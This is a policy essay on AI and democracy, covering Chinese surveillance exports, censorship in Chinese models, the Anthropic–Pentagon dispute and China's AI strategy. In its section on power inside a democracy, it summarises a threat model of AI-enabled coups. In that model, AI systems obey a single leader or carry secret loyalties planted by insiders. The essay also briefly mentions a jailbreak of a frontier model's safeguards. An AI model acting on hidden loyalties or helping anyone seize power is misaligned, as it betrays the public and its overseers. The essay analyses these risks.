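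Their examples are mostly about bad data rather than AI. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, China built an online system for reporting disease. When a new coronavirus appeared in Wuhan in late 2019, local officials didn't use the system and punished the doctor who raised the alarm. In Xi Jinping's campaign against rural poverty, officials moved people from their homes into city apartments to improve the statistics, and Xi later questioned uniform targets. Better software wouldn't have helped in either case, because officials had reasons to hide the truth.

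This is a good argument about how autocracies make policy, but a weaker one about whether they survive. Facial recognition can help police find a protest's organisers even if the government doesn't know why people are protesting. A government may also accept many wrongful arrests, since fear of arrest can deter others from joining. *AI-tocracy* measured unrest over a few years, while Farrell and colleagues expect the damage to build up slowly, so both could be right. Nobody has yet shown that Chinese officials who rely more on AI make worse decisions than those who rely on it less.

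The argument is not entirely reassuring for other countries either. According to the essay's subtitle, AI "makes dictators more dangerous", and a ruler with false beliefs about his own strength may be more likely to start a war. Farrell and colleagues suggest that Putin invaded Ukraine partly because he misjudged Ukrainian morale and his own army. But they reject the idea that the main question is whether China or the United States wins a race.

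They also object to the Western picture of China's social credit system as an all-seeing machine, and describe a messy collection of institutions that has more in common with American credit reporting. In Tech Policy Press' *New Book Challenges Assumptions on Digital Governance in China*, Daniela Stockmann, a scholar of digital governance, also thinks the usual top-down picture doesn't fit the evidence. By contrast, CNAS (2023), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, quotes Xi as wanting a system in which the untrustworthy can't "move a single step". Xi's stated aim doesn't show how well the system works.

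### Who buys surveillance AI, and from whom?

CNAS wrote that at least 80 countries had adopted Chinese police and surveillance technology, and took this as a sign that China's model was spreading. The number is plausible, but many of those countries are democracies.

Political scientist Steven Feldstein found AI surveillance in at least 75 of the 176 countries in his index for the Carnegie Endowment, *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (2019). Chinese companies supplied 63 countries and American companies 32. Governments used it in 51% of advanced democracies but only 37% of closed autocracies, which lack meaningful elections.

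However, the index is a poor guide to repression because it records whether a country has the technology, not how the government uses it. It includes systems used to manage traffic as well as those used to track journalists. Advanced democracies are also richer and buy more technology of every kind. Feldstein described the index as only a snapshot, since he had one full-time researcher and some volunteers.

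Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025), who also wrote *AI-tocracy*, started from Feldstein's sources and built a much larger dataset for *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*. They searched company websites and news reports for international deals between 2008 and 2021 and found 1,636. China was the largest exporter with 250, followed by the United States with 215.

| Average number of deals per importing country | Mature democracies | Autocracies and weak democracies |
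|---|---|---|
| All suppliers | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| From China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| From the United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Mature democracies bought more than twice as much in total, which fits Feldstein's index. But Beraja and colleagues conclude that autocracies and weak democracies are "more likely to import surveillance AI", by which they mean relative to trade in other advanced technologies, such as robots and genomic products. Among countries of similar economic size and distance from the seller, autocracies and weak democracies were less likely than mature democracies to import those other technologies, but about equally likely to import surveillance AI. So they do have a particular demand for it, but the conclusion on its own could easily be misread to mean that they buy more of it than mature democracies do.

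Relative to its other advanced exports, China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy. That estimate is imprecise, with a range of roughly 2 to 42 points. For American exports, the difference was close to zero. Only three of the 23 American companies in the data (IBM, Microsoft and Google) had announced limits on such sales, the earliest in 2018. Those limits can't explain China's tilt toward autocracies and weak democracies, because it also appears in deals made before 2018.

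The data comes largely from public announcements, and American companies may keep quiet about sales to unpleasant governments. Beraja and colleagues therefore repeated their comparisons between China and the rest of the world without American exports, and got similar results. But they could see the price of only about 5% of deals, so they counted a camera system for one building much like a system for a capital city.

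The timing of purchases suggests that some governments buy surveillance AI to deal with their opponents rather than for routine purposes such as managing traffic. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to buy it from China in years when they had more unrest. They did not buy more from the United States in those years, and mature democracies with unrest did not buy more from China. Imports of Chinese weapons followed the same pattern, but Chinese investment in construction did not. The result for AI is statistically borderline.

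### Does the technology change the importer?

Even if repressive governments prefer Chinese surveillance AI, that doesn't show that the technology makes them more repressive. A government that has decided to crush its opponents will probably buy cameras and weapons and interfere with elections at about the same time.

Beraja and colleagues compared how election quality changed between the mid-2000s and about 2020 in 46 autocracies and weak democracies. It fell more in countries that had imported more Chinese surveillance AI during years of high unrest. They don't claim that the imports caused the decline, and they suggest that a government's decision to tighten control may explain both. Imports of American surveillance AI during unrest were associated with a similar decline, although that estimate is less certain. Mature democracies that bought the Chinese technology showed no clear decline.

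They also found that only one of the 21 heavier importers later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 lighter ones. This is consistent with the technology helping rulers stay in power, but a difference of four countries could easily be chance, and the governments that imported most may already have been the most determined to keep power.

These numbers support a modest version of the second claim. Chinese companies sell tools to governments that want to repress people, and the tools probably help. They seem to reduce unrest in China, and there's no obvious reason they wouldn't work elsewhere. But a buyer also needs trained police, good identity records and reliable electricity, which some importers lack. There is only weak evidence for the stronger version, that the technology turns reasonably free countries into autocracies.

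Yoo and Mueller, the internet scholars whom Ding cites against Anthropic, doubt that infrastructure brings a political system with it. *The Beijing Effect*, a law article based partly on fieldwork, gives a reason for that doubt by attributing China's influence to "pull" as well as "push": governments in emerging economies want cheap digital infrastructure and control over their own data, and some imitate Chinese rules because those rules suit them. On this account, a government that couldn't buy from Huawei might still adopt similar rules and look for another supplier.

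Cambodia and Malaysia show how much the effect of Chinese technology depends on the government buying it. ARTICLE 19 (2024), an organisation that defends freedom of expression, examined both countries' digital partnerships with China. Since 2021 Cambodia has been working to route its internet traffic through a national gateway, which would allow online censorship similar to China's Great Firewall. Malaysia also works with Chinese companies but has not gone nearly as far. ARTICLE 19 worries that it could if its policies changed. That concern seems right, because infrastructure can make repression easier for a later government even if the one that bought it had no such plans.

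The sales may also owe less to the Digital Silk Road, China's programme for building digital infrastructure abroad, than people often assume. Huawei and its rival ZTE were building networks and data centres around the world in the early 2000s, well before the programme had a name, as the Carnegie Endowment (2020) pointed out. Even when Beijing has a plan, its main aim may not be to export its form of government. In *Discourse and Norms along China's Digital Silk Road*, a study of how Chinese-language texts describe the programme, Carrozza (2025) accepts that it may make digital authoritarianism easier, but also sees a broader aim of making developing countries dependent on Chinese technology. An American official could reasonably worry about that dependence even in a country that stayed democratic.

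China also tries to shape technical standards. In Global Voices' *How China's model of internet censorship is getting traction in Asia* (2025), a researcher from ARTICLE 19 points to China's efforts to promote its own facial-recognition standards at the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency. A standard can outlast any one contract and bind suppliers from other countries. But it could have little effect, since a government can use equipment built to a Chinese standard without adopting Chinese policing methods.

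### Censorship inside the models

Chinese language models could carry Beijing's influence abroad through the answers they give users, whereas cameras record people for whoever operates them. Developers shape a model's answers, and Chinese rules require generative AI to reflect "core socialist values", so one would expect the answers to follow the government's line.

To a large extent, exported Chinese models carry Chinese state censorship and narratives with them. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked models from China and elsewhere 145 questions about Chinese politics, and the Chinese models refused to answer much more often. In September 2025, the US government's AI testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reported that DeepSeek's models echoed inaccurate or misleading CCP narratives four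 times as often as the American models it tested.

CAISI works for a government that is competing with China, and Trump's AI Action Plan told it to look for censorship. Those are reasons to check its method, but independent researchers found censorship too. A ratio is also a poor measure of how often ordinary users will notice censorship. They will probably never see it when they ask for help with a spreadsheet, but may see it immediately if they ask about the Tiananmen Square massacre.

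The harm depends on how people use the model. A school that adopts a Chinese chatbot for history lessons could give its pupils a distorted account for years. A company that downloads an open-weight model can retrain it to remove distortions, as Perplexity did with DeepSeek's R1, but most companies won't, and some distortions may be hard to find. None of this shows that users become more favourable to autocracy. To show that, researchers would have to study users' opinions as well as the models' answers.

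Who leads in AI matters here, because if the best and cheapest models were Chinese, more people would use them and get censored answers. But price and availability may matter as much as capability. A Chinese open-weight model that is six months behind but free can reach more people than a better American model with a fee for every use.

### Does repression need a frontier model?

Almost all the evidence on AI and repression predates ChatGPT. The contracts studied in *AI-tocracy* end in 2019, and the data on export deals end in 2021. The facial recognition that police used in those years is now old, but it still seems to have reduced unrest. Governments need cameras, databases and adequate software for this kind of policing, so an American lead in frontier models would not take the capability away from them.

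Language models add the ability to read and listen on a huge scale, and older models may be good enough for this too. Suppose a government wanted to check 100 short messages a day from each of a billion people. At about 30 tokens (fragments of words) per message, it would have to process 3 trillion tokens a day. An H100 chip running a small model can read at least 10,000 tokens a second, so about 3,500 chips would be enough. Even if the real number were ten times higher, it would be under 4% of the million or so H100 equivalents that ChinaTalk estimates China has in domestically designed chips alone. This rough calculation ignores the work of collecting the messages, but it suggests that neither a lack of frontier models nor a chip shortage would prevent this kind of monitoring.

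If the small model wrongly flagged one message in a thousand, it would produce 100 million false alarms a day, far more than any police force could investigate. A larger, more capable model would make fewer mistakes, but the government could use it only to sort the flagged messages, and it wouldn't have to be the best in the world. The government could also tolerate errors that a court in a democracy would not.

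A few kinds of repression could benefit from the most advanced AI. One is hacking the phones and computers of exiles, because defenders fix known weaknesses and attackers need to find new ones. Another is using AI-directed drones or robots to replace soldiers and police who might refuse to fire on a crowd. That would remove one of the oldest limits on a dictator's power, and it is the best reason to think that future AI could enable much worse repression than anything in the studies so far. No government has yet done this, so it remains a forecast.

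Even then, being first to develop more advanced AI matters less for repression at home than for war. An army benefits from having better weapons than its enemy, but a ruler who wants to control his own citizens only needs to stay ahead of them, which he can do with an older model. A lead would still let democracies prepare their own defences and perhaps protect dissidents abroad.

The evidence on surveillance exports supports narrower measures than a general race to build the most advanced AI, and these could do some good whichever country had the best model. Governments could restrict sales of facial recognition and the equipment it runs on to police forces that persecute political opponents, and offer poorer countries affordable alternatives with legal limits on their use. The restrictions would have to cover American and European suppliers too, or customers could switch to them.

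## Is a lead for the United States a lead for democracy?

Even if AI helps autocrats as much as critics of China fear, an American lead protects democracy only under three conditions. Americans must be able to stop their own government and companies from misusing AI. The countries that receive American AI must use it in ways a democracy could defend. And allied democracies must have a real share of the lead, since otherwise it belongs to the United States alone.

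### Power inside a democracy

Anyone who wants to overthrow a democracy needs many helpers, as a dictator does. A president who refused to leave office would need soldiers to protect him and officials to keep the government running, and he would fail if enough of them declined to help.

In 2025 Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued that AI could remove this protection, even in an established democracy. Their summary, Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, concerns AI that surpasses the best human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. They think the likeliest people to attempt such a coup are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects. They describe three dangers:

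- Leaders could have an AI workforce that is loyal only to them. Soldiers sometimes refuse unlawful orders, but an AI system trained to obey one commander might not.
- AI could have secret loyalties. An insider at an AI company might train a model to serve him while it appeared to serve the army that bought it.
- A few people could gain sole access to the most powerful AI, for instance by using a new model for months before anyone outside their company or agency could.

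For the competition argument, it matters who within the United States holds the lead, as well as how large it is. If a single company or agency held the whole lead over China that Anthropic wants, nobody else in the country would have anything comparable to resist it with. *The Manhattan Trap*, a paper on racing to superintelligence, also raises this danger. The danger would be smaller if several rival companies shared the lead and Congress had its own access to their models.

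This is a forecast about AI that doesn't exist yet. A Chinese lead wouldn't remove the danger either, because Americans would still have powerful AI at home.

Dario Amodei accepts much of this. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he ranked the groups he most feared might misuse AI to gain or keep power, putting the CCP first, democracies with advanced AI second, undemocratic countries with large data centres third and AI companies fourth. He worried about democracies because AI tools need so few operators that a government could use them to get around the safeguards that stop its army and intelligence services from turning on citizens. He added that some democracies are already losing those safeguards.

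Amodei argues that democracies should use AI for national defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He would rule out mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home. He finds it harder to draw a line for fully autonomous weapons and AI military strategists, because democracies might need both to defend themselves. He wants close oversight of these, perhaps by branches of government other than the executive, so that a handful of people couldn't command an army of drones on their own.

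Amodei doesn't think existing law is enough. The US government could probably record every conversation on every street corner without violating the Constitution. In the past nobody could have sorted through the recordings, but AI could transcribe them all and work out the political loyalties of most citizens. He would support new legislation against such abuses, and perhaps a constitutional amendment.

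Ranking AI companies last is convenient for the head of one, and Amodei admits that the subject is awkward for him. He ranks them last because they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure. Davidson and colleagues put company leaders among the most likely plotters, but the disagreement may be small in practice, since a president would need a company's models and a chief executive would probably need allies in government. The Decoder reported that critics of the essay also pointed to Anthropic's $200 million Pentagon contract and its partnerships with Palantir, which helps US immigration authorities track migrants.

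### Anthropic and the Pentagon

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration now calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the negotiations in detail. In January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put wording similar to "all lawful uses" into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

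Amodei (2026) began *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* with the competition argument, writing that AI was vital for defending democracies and defeating their autocratic adversaries. He then gave different reasons for the two exceptions.

He objected to mass domestic surveillance because he considered it incompatible with democratic values. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because he thought current models weren't reliable enough. He thought such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, and had offered to work with the Pentagon to make them more reliable. Better AI could therefore resolve much of his objection to the weapons, but it would make the surveillance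 problem worse.

The Pentagon's case was about who should decide how the military uses a supplier's product. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto over the department. Trump later accused the company of trying to make the military "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution". Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, made the case more calmly for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's agenda. Thayer accepted that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but argued that the military can't plan properly if a critical supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product.

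This is a serious democratic argument. Voters can remove a president but not Amodei, and few people would want a defence contractor to decide how the country fights. Amodei agreed that military decisions belong to the Pentagon. But a promise to use AI lawfully offers little protection if the law permits the surveillance that worries people. Anthropic also left the government free to buy the same service elsewhere.

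Anthropic's terms were a weak safeguard for the public. The company couldn't enforce them technically or directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. If Hegseth was right about the other suppliers, one company's refusal might only have changed which model the Pentagon used, whereas legislation would bind every supplier.

#### What happened when Anthropic refused

At the February meeting Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it didn't, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's affiliates, and other agencies, or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires. Amodei pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, because one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated Claude as essential to it.

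More than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that defence contractors could not do any business with the company. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) replied that the law covered only work done under Pentagon contracts. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the formal letter that followed was limited to such work. He offered to keep supplying Claude at nominal cost until the military had replaced it.

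Hegseth had used two different laws to designate Anthropic, so the company challenged him in two courts.

| | California | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court | Federal appeals court |
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252, a procurement law for the military | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Who can create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
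| Decision | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon by 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. The Pentagon's whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum, which officials wrote after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. By the time of the ruling, the government had largely dropped its claim that Anthropic could get into Claude after the military had installed it, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models. Its remaining complaint was that it couldn't trust a company that criticised it in the press. Lin confirmed that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers but may not punish one for its opinions.

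The law at issue in Washington covers the risk that anyone might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product, and the majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation, according to The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's good intentions but thought intentions didn't matter, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as this kind of risk, as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

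The Washington ruling could affect many companies besides Anthropic, since most AI developers train their models to refuse some requests. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the judges relied partly on Anthropic having trained the model and being able, in theory, to send updates. The same is true of any company that builds and maintains an AI system. An official would still have to find that the risk was significant and that no milder measure would be enough, but the ruling gives other companies a reason not to ask for exceptions.

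Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude and bar contractors from using it in their defence work, though other agencies may still use it.

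Both sides say they are defending American strength, so wanting the United States to lead doesn't settle which side to take. *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (Foretek, 2026) reports that Trump said Anthropic was putting national security in jeopardy, while Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, and other former officials told the court that the company's position improves the American edge in AI. The court cases concern how the government may treat a supplier that objects to surveillance, so they haven't settled whether the surveillance itself is allowed.

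### How democratic is the United States?

V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg, rates democracy around the world by asking experts on each country to score matters such as judicial independence and media freedom. Its 2026 report moved the United States from the highest category, liberal democracy, to electoral democracy, where elections are competitive but checks on the government are weaker. Freedom House, an American research and advocacy group, gave the United States 84 points out of 100 and China 9 for 2024, the year before Trump returned to office. The US score was ten points lower than in the group's 2010 report.

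These scores depend on judgement. The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng argued in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024) that experts may have become harsher because they read so much about democratic decline. More objective measures, such as how often governments lose elections, showed little decline worldwide. V-Dem adjusts for experts who are stricter than their colleagues, but it's much harder to correct for all of them becoming harsher at once. Objective measures can miss real decline, because a government can pressure judges and companies for years before election results change. Critics of Freedom House have more often accused it of being too kind to the United States and its allies.

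None of these objections comes close to eliminating the 75-point gap between the United States and China. But the decline still matters because if a lead in AI lasts for decades, later American governments will hold it too, and people who support it for democracy's sake are betting that those governments will be democratic.

### Democratic AI in a monarchy

OpenAI set out its civil-liberties definition of democratic AI in May 2025, when it launched OpenAI for Countries, a programme that helps foreign governments build data centres and adopt AI. The first project was Stargate UAE, a planned one-gigawatt computing cluster in Abu Dhabi. OpenAI's main local partner is G42, an AI company whose chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother.

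The United Arab Emirates is a federation of hereditary monarchies with no political parties, and Freedom House gave it 18 points out of 100 for 2024. Its rulers don't have to win an election or persuade an independent legislature before they use AI to watch their citizens. Under OpenAI's definition, democratic AI should prevent governments from amassing control. That is hard to reconcile with a data centre whose main local partner is chaired by the national security adviser. The project fits better with the idea that democratic AI is simply AI from American companies.

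The defence is that the Emirates will get advanced AI from somewhere, and it is better for that technology to be American than Chinese. This argument has some merit. G42 used to work with Huawei and moved away from Chinese suppliers as it sought American partners, so Washington gained influence. American companies that run the systems may also be able to refuse some requests, and the United States can require licences for the chips. A Chinese supplier would be less likely to object if the Emirati government wanted to monitor dissidents.

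That defence would be more convincing if the contracts limited what the Emirati government may do with the computing power and let someone outside the country check. Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude, even though it had a written policy and its customer was subject to American courts. Such terms would be at least as hard to enforce in Abu Dhabi. Without them, the project may serve American interests by keeping Huawei out of a market, but do little for people in the Emirates.

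In his essay, Amodei also worries that undemocratic governments could seize the data centres on their territory and use the AI there for their own ends. He considers this a smaller threat than China, because a government that can run frontier models can't necessarily develop better ones. His coalition plan wouldn't keep such governments out, since the United Arab Emirates could meet the terms he and Pottinger proposed in 2025 without giving its citizens any more say.

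### Do allies share in the lead?

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Mint's *Anthropic ‘abruptly’ disables Fable 5, Mythos 5*. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. In response, Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, Americans included, and kept its other models running.

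Officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards that limit its use for tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities. According to Verdict's *Anthropic suspends Fable 5, Mythos 5 access for foreign nationals*, the company replied that it had received only verbal evidence, that the method exposed a few minor flaws already known to defenders, and that other public models could find similar flaws without a jailbreak. It warned that applying the same standard across the industry would stop almost all new frontier releases.

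Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, and the government may have known things it didn't share. A state also has good reason to act quickly if a model might help people attack hospitals or power grids. The Indian Express' *You might not be able to use Anthropic’s Fable 5* pointed out that Anthropic itself had called days earlier for government powers to block models that pose catastrophic risks.

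The order divided users by nationality, which was a strange choice if the danger was that anyone could misuse the model. It would have let an American criminal keep using Fable 5 while excluding a German hospital. Dean Ball, a former White House official, thought users might have to prove their citizenship.

The order made no exception for allies. The UK's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before its release, but the order treated its British staff like any other foreign nationals. The diffusion rule of January 2025 had at least given 18 allies and partners privileged status. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the June order the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Stanciuc (2026), in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*, describes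 it as a reversal of policy. Until then, the controls had mostly covered chips and other hardware, while the administration encouraged other countries to build on American AI.

For a company in France or Japan, this makes American AI less attractive to build on. Allies supply many of the chips and chipmaking tools behind the American lead, but that gives them no say over the finished models. Altman described a future in which the United States and its allies would spread access to AI together. In June, Washington withdrew access on its own, through an order addressed only to an American company.

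Once a customer has downloaded an open-weight model, including a Chinese one, nobody can switch it off remotely. A cautious foreign government might therefore accept a somewhat weaker model that it controls, or pay for its own. A few more orders like this one could drive away the partners that Anthropic expects an American lead to attract. Washington could reduce the damage by promising allies notice and a way to appeal. But the suspension was one incident, and China's government also controls exports and could restrict its companies' newest models in a crisis.

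### Can a flawed democracy correct itself?

Supporters of the competition argument can accept all these faults and still prefer an American lead, because they need to show only that Americans have ways to correct their government that people in China lack. The Pentagon dispute is good evidence for this. Amodei publicly refused a demand from the defence secretary, sued him, and won one of the two cases. His supporters in court included 149 former judges, the American Civil Liberties Union, the libertarian Cato Institute, and employees of OpenAI and Google, his main competitors. Newspapers reported the dispute throughout, and voters can take it into account at the next election.

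The same thing is hard to imagine in China. After Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, criticised financial regulators in 2020, officials halted the stock market listing of his company Ant, and he disappeared from public view for months. No court had the power to overrule the Party. Someone choosing only between an American and a Chinese lead has a strong reason to choose the American one.

The reply is weaker as a reason to leave the American government alone. Lin ruled six months after Trump's order, about as long as Sullivan estimates the entire American lead in AI to be. If AI advances as fast as Anthropic expects, courts may often rule on models that are already out of date. Courts also depend on someone bringing a case. Anthropic knew what the Pentagon had demanded, but citizens may never learn that a classified system has been reading their messages.

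The competition argument can make correction harder. In April the Washington appeals court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It weighed a limited financial risk to one company against judges interfering with the military's supply of AI "during an active military conflict". The conflict was real, and judges have long deferred to the government in wartime. But if officials persuade judges that competition with China is a permanent emergency, judges may defer in peacetime too.

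People outside the United States have even fewer remedies. An Indonesian can't vote in American elections and may have no practical way to challenge an order that cuts off a model her business depends on. She might still prefer American leadership to Chinese, since American newspapers and courts sometimes expose or stop abuses that affect foreigners. But she would have good reason to ask for more, such as guaranteed access or a role in setting the rules.

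The reply also depends on courts, newspapers and elections continuing to work once AI is much more powerful, which Davidson and colleagues doubt. If they are right, Congress would need to limit domestic surveillance and spread control of the most capable systems before anyone can use them to escape those checks. Some of those limits might slow the Pentagon, but people who want the lead because the United States is a democracy should be willing to accept that.

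## Is China running the race the argument describes?

The choice between an American and a Chinese lead in AI matters most if China is trying to get ahead and would use its lead to dominate everyone else. Whether China is trying depends on which race people mean, and American officials seldom specify. Donald Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which Rendall and colleagues quote, could refer to at least three races.

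- The AGI race: the winner builds AGI or superintelligence first and gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all rivals lastingly.
- The military race: armies compete to use AI in drones, targeting, hacking and planning. One side can stay ahead for years without ever winning outright.
- The market race: countries compete to use AI throughout their own economies and to sell it abroad.

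China is plainly competing for markets and military uses, but whether it is racing to build AGI is disputed. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the belief behind an AGI race the dominance doctrine. On this view, AI takes over AI research, so the leader improves faster than its rivals and the gap keeps growing. The leader then uses AI to design new weapons, perhaps including missile defences that cancel out a rival's nuclear deterrent. It can then disarm its opponents with little loss to itself and stop them from building AI of their own. Someone who believes this has to treat even a small Chinese lead as a catastrophe, whereas with a similar Chinese lead in the market race, American companies would lose some customers.

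### What Beijing says it wants

The best-known sceptic is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), he concluded that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence to gain lasting dominance was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues quote this conclusion with approval. Amadori and colleagues quote him as finding it plausible that AI will at some point let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely, but he denies that China is pursuing such an advantage.

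In a 2025 article for The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, wrote that most of Beijing's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent and that the country's top leaders hadn't made it a national target. They saw no sign of a Chinese counterpart to the Manhattan Project-style AGI program that a US congressional commission had recommended for America in 2024.

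Chinese policy documents mostly support critics who doubt that China is racing to build AGI. The AI+ Initiative, the country's most comprehensive AI strategy, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. Its main aims are to boost the economy and cope with demographic change, and it resembles Internet+, a 2015 programme for bringing businesses online. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Transformer that the Party has long asked what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals over the next five years.

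According to ITnews' *Китай робить штучний інтелект абсолютним стратегічним пріоритетом*, the 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, names AI more than 50 times and targets 70% adoption across the economy by 2027 and 90% by 2030. A country could meet both targets with models well behind the frontier. On general AI, the plan promises only to "explore development paths". As reported in ECNS's *AI push moves innovation into everyday life* (2026), the Party Central Committee's recommendations for the plan listed quantum technology, nuclear fusion, brain-computer interfaces and robots with AI among the new drivers of growth, but not AGI.

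Policy in the second half of 2026 has continued in the same direction:

- In July, China's economic planning commission and other departments issued a plan for cooperation with other countries. It covers open-source sharing, cross-border data and help for developing countries, according to Global Times' *China issues action plan for AI cooperation, development* (2026).
- In August, a vice minister of industry said that AI was now largely integrated across China's industrial chain, from research to maintenance. Xinhua's *China unveils roadmap for AI, NEV industrial upgrading* (2026) gives no figures for how intensively factories use it.
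- In October, the industry ministry set targets for 2028 that include AI development platforms in more than 20,000 large software companies and 100 flagship applications for AI agents, according to ChinaTechNews' *National 'AI Plus Software' Blueprint Promoted as China's State Council Accelerates Integration* (2026).

These are plans for winning markets. But the October plan overlaps with the AGI race because it also promotes advanced AI programming tools, and AI companies use such tools to build better AI. A ministry could speed up AGI research this way while thinking only about software exports.

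Public plans are limited evidence of what Beijing wants. They mostly set targets for officials, and no official could safely promise AGI by a given year. A government that wanted superintelligence for military dominance also might not announce it. How Beijing uses scarce chips and money is better evidence because it is harder to fake.

### What Beijing does with its chips and money

Transformer argues that a serious state effort to build AGI would require centralising compute, and points out that the Chinese government hasn't moved to do so. Xinhua put China's "intelligent computing capacity" at 2,185 exaflops at the end of June 2026. If officials counted in 16-bit arithmetic, the usual measure for AI, that equals roughly 2.2 million H100s, less than a tenth of what ChinaTalk estimates the United States has. Companies use much of this capacity to serve customers, so a state project large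 enough to rival the leading American labs would have to take chips from those companies.

Beijing's refusal to let in most of the H200s that Chinese companies had ordered is even stronger evidence that China isn't running this race. A government that expected AGI by 2028 and thought the winner would take everything would be unlikely to turn down its best chance to catch up in compute. Perhaps Beijing wants AGI in the 2030s and would rather build it on chips that Washington can't cut off, but that would be a slower contest than the one Anthropic's *2028* describes.

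Chinese companies have also published the weights of many of their strongest models, and InfoCom's *Η Κίνα ετοιμάζει τη δική της παγκόσμια τεχνολογική αυτοκρατορία* (2026) describes open models as a pillar of the new Five-Year Plan. Publishing weights makes much more sense for a country that wants foreign customers to build on its technology than for one seeking a monopoly on superintelligence, since it gives rivals the model. Rendall and colleagues also see far less secrecy today than in the nuclear arms race. The pattern could change, and Anthropic says Chinese labs are already keeping their best models private more often.

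Spending is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Transformer reports that Zhipu AI, a leading Chinese developer, raised about $2 billion from private funding and its stock market listing combined, whereas Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI. The comparison is a little unfair because Zhipu is a start-up and China also has giants such as Alibaba. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says more broadly that American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres to create AGI, while Chinese developers compete on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical machines.

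Chan attributes this to both Beijing's priorities and the constraints on Chinese companies. The two are hard to separate, because a developer that can't buy enough chips will work on efficiency whatever its ambitions. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety consultancy, also thinks it would make little sense for Chinese labs to bet everything on scale when they have fewer chips and less capital. In her view, China's strengths are its factories, its data from particular industries and its many mid-level engineers, which suit a strategy of spreading AI widely. This explains why China isn't sprinting now, but it also implies that China might choose differently if it had plenty of chips, which is a point in favour of export controls.

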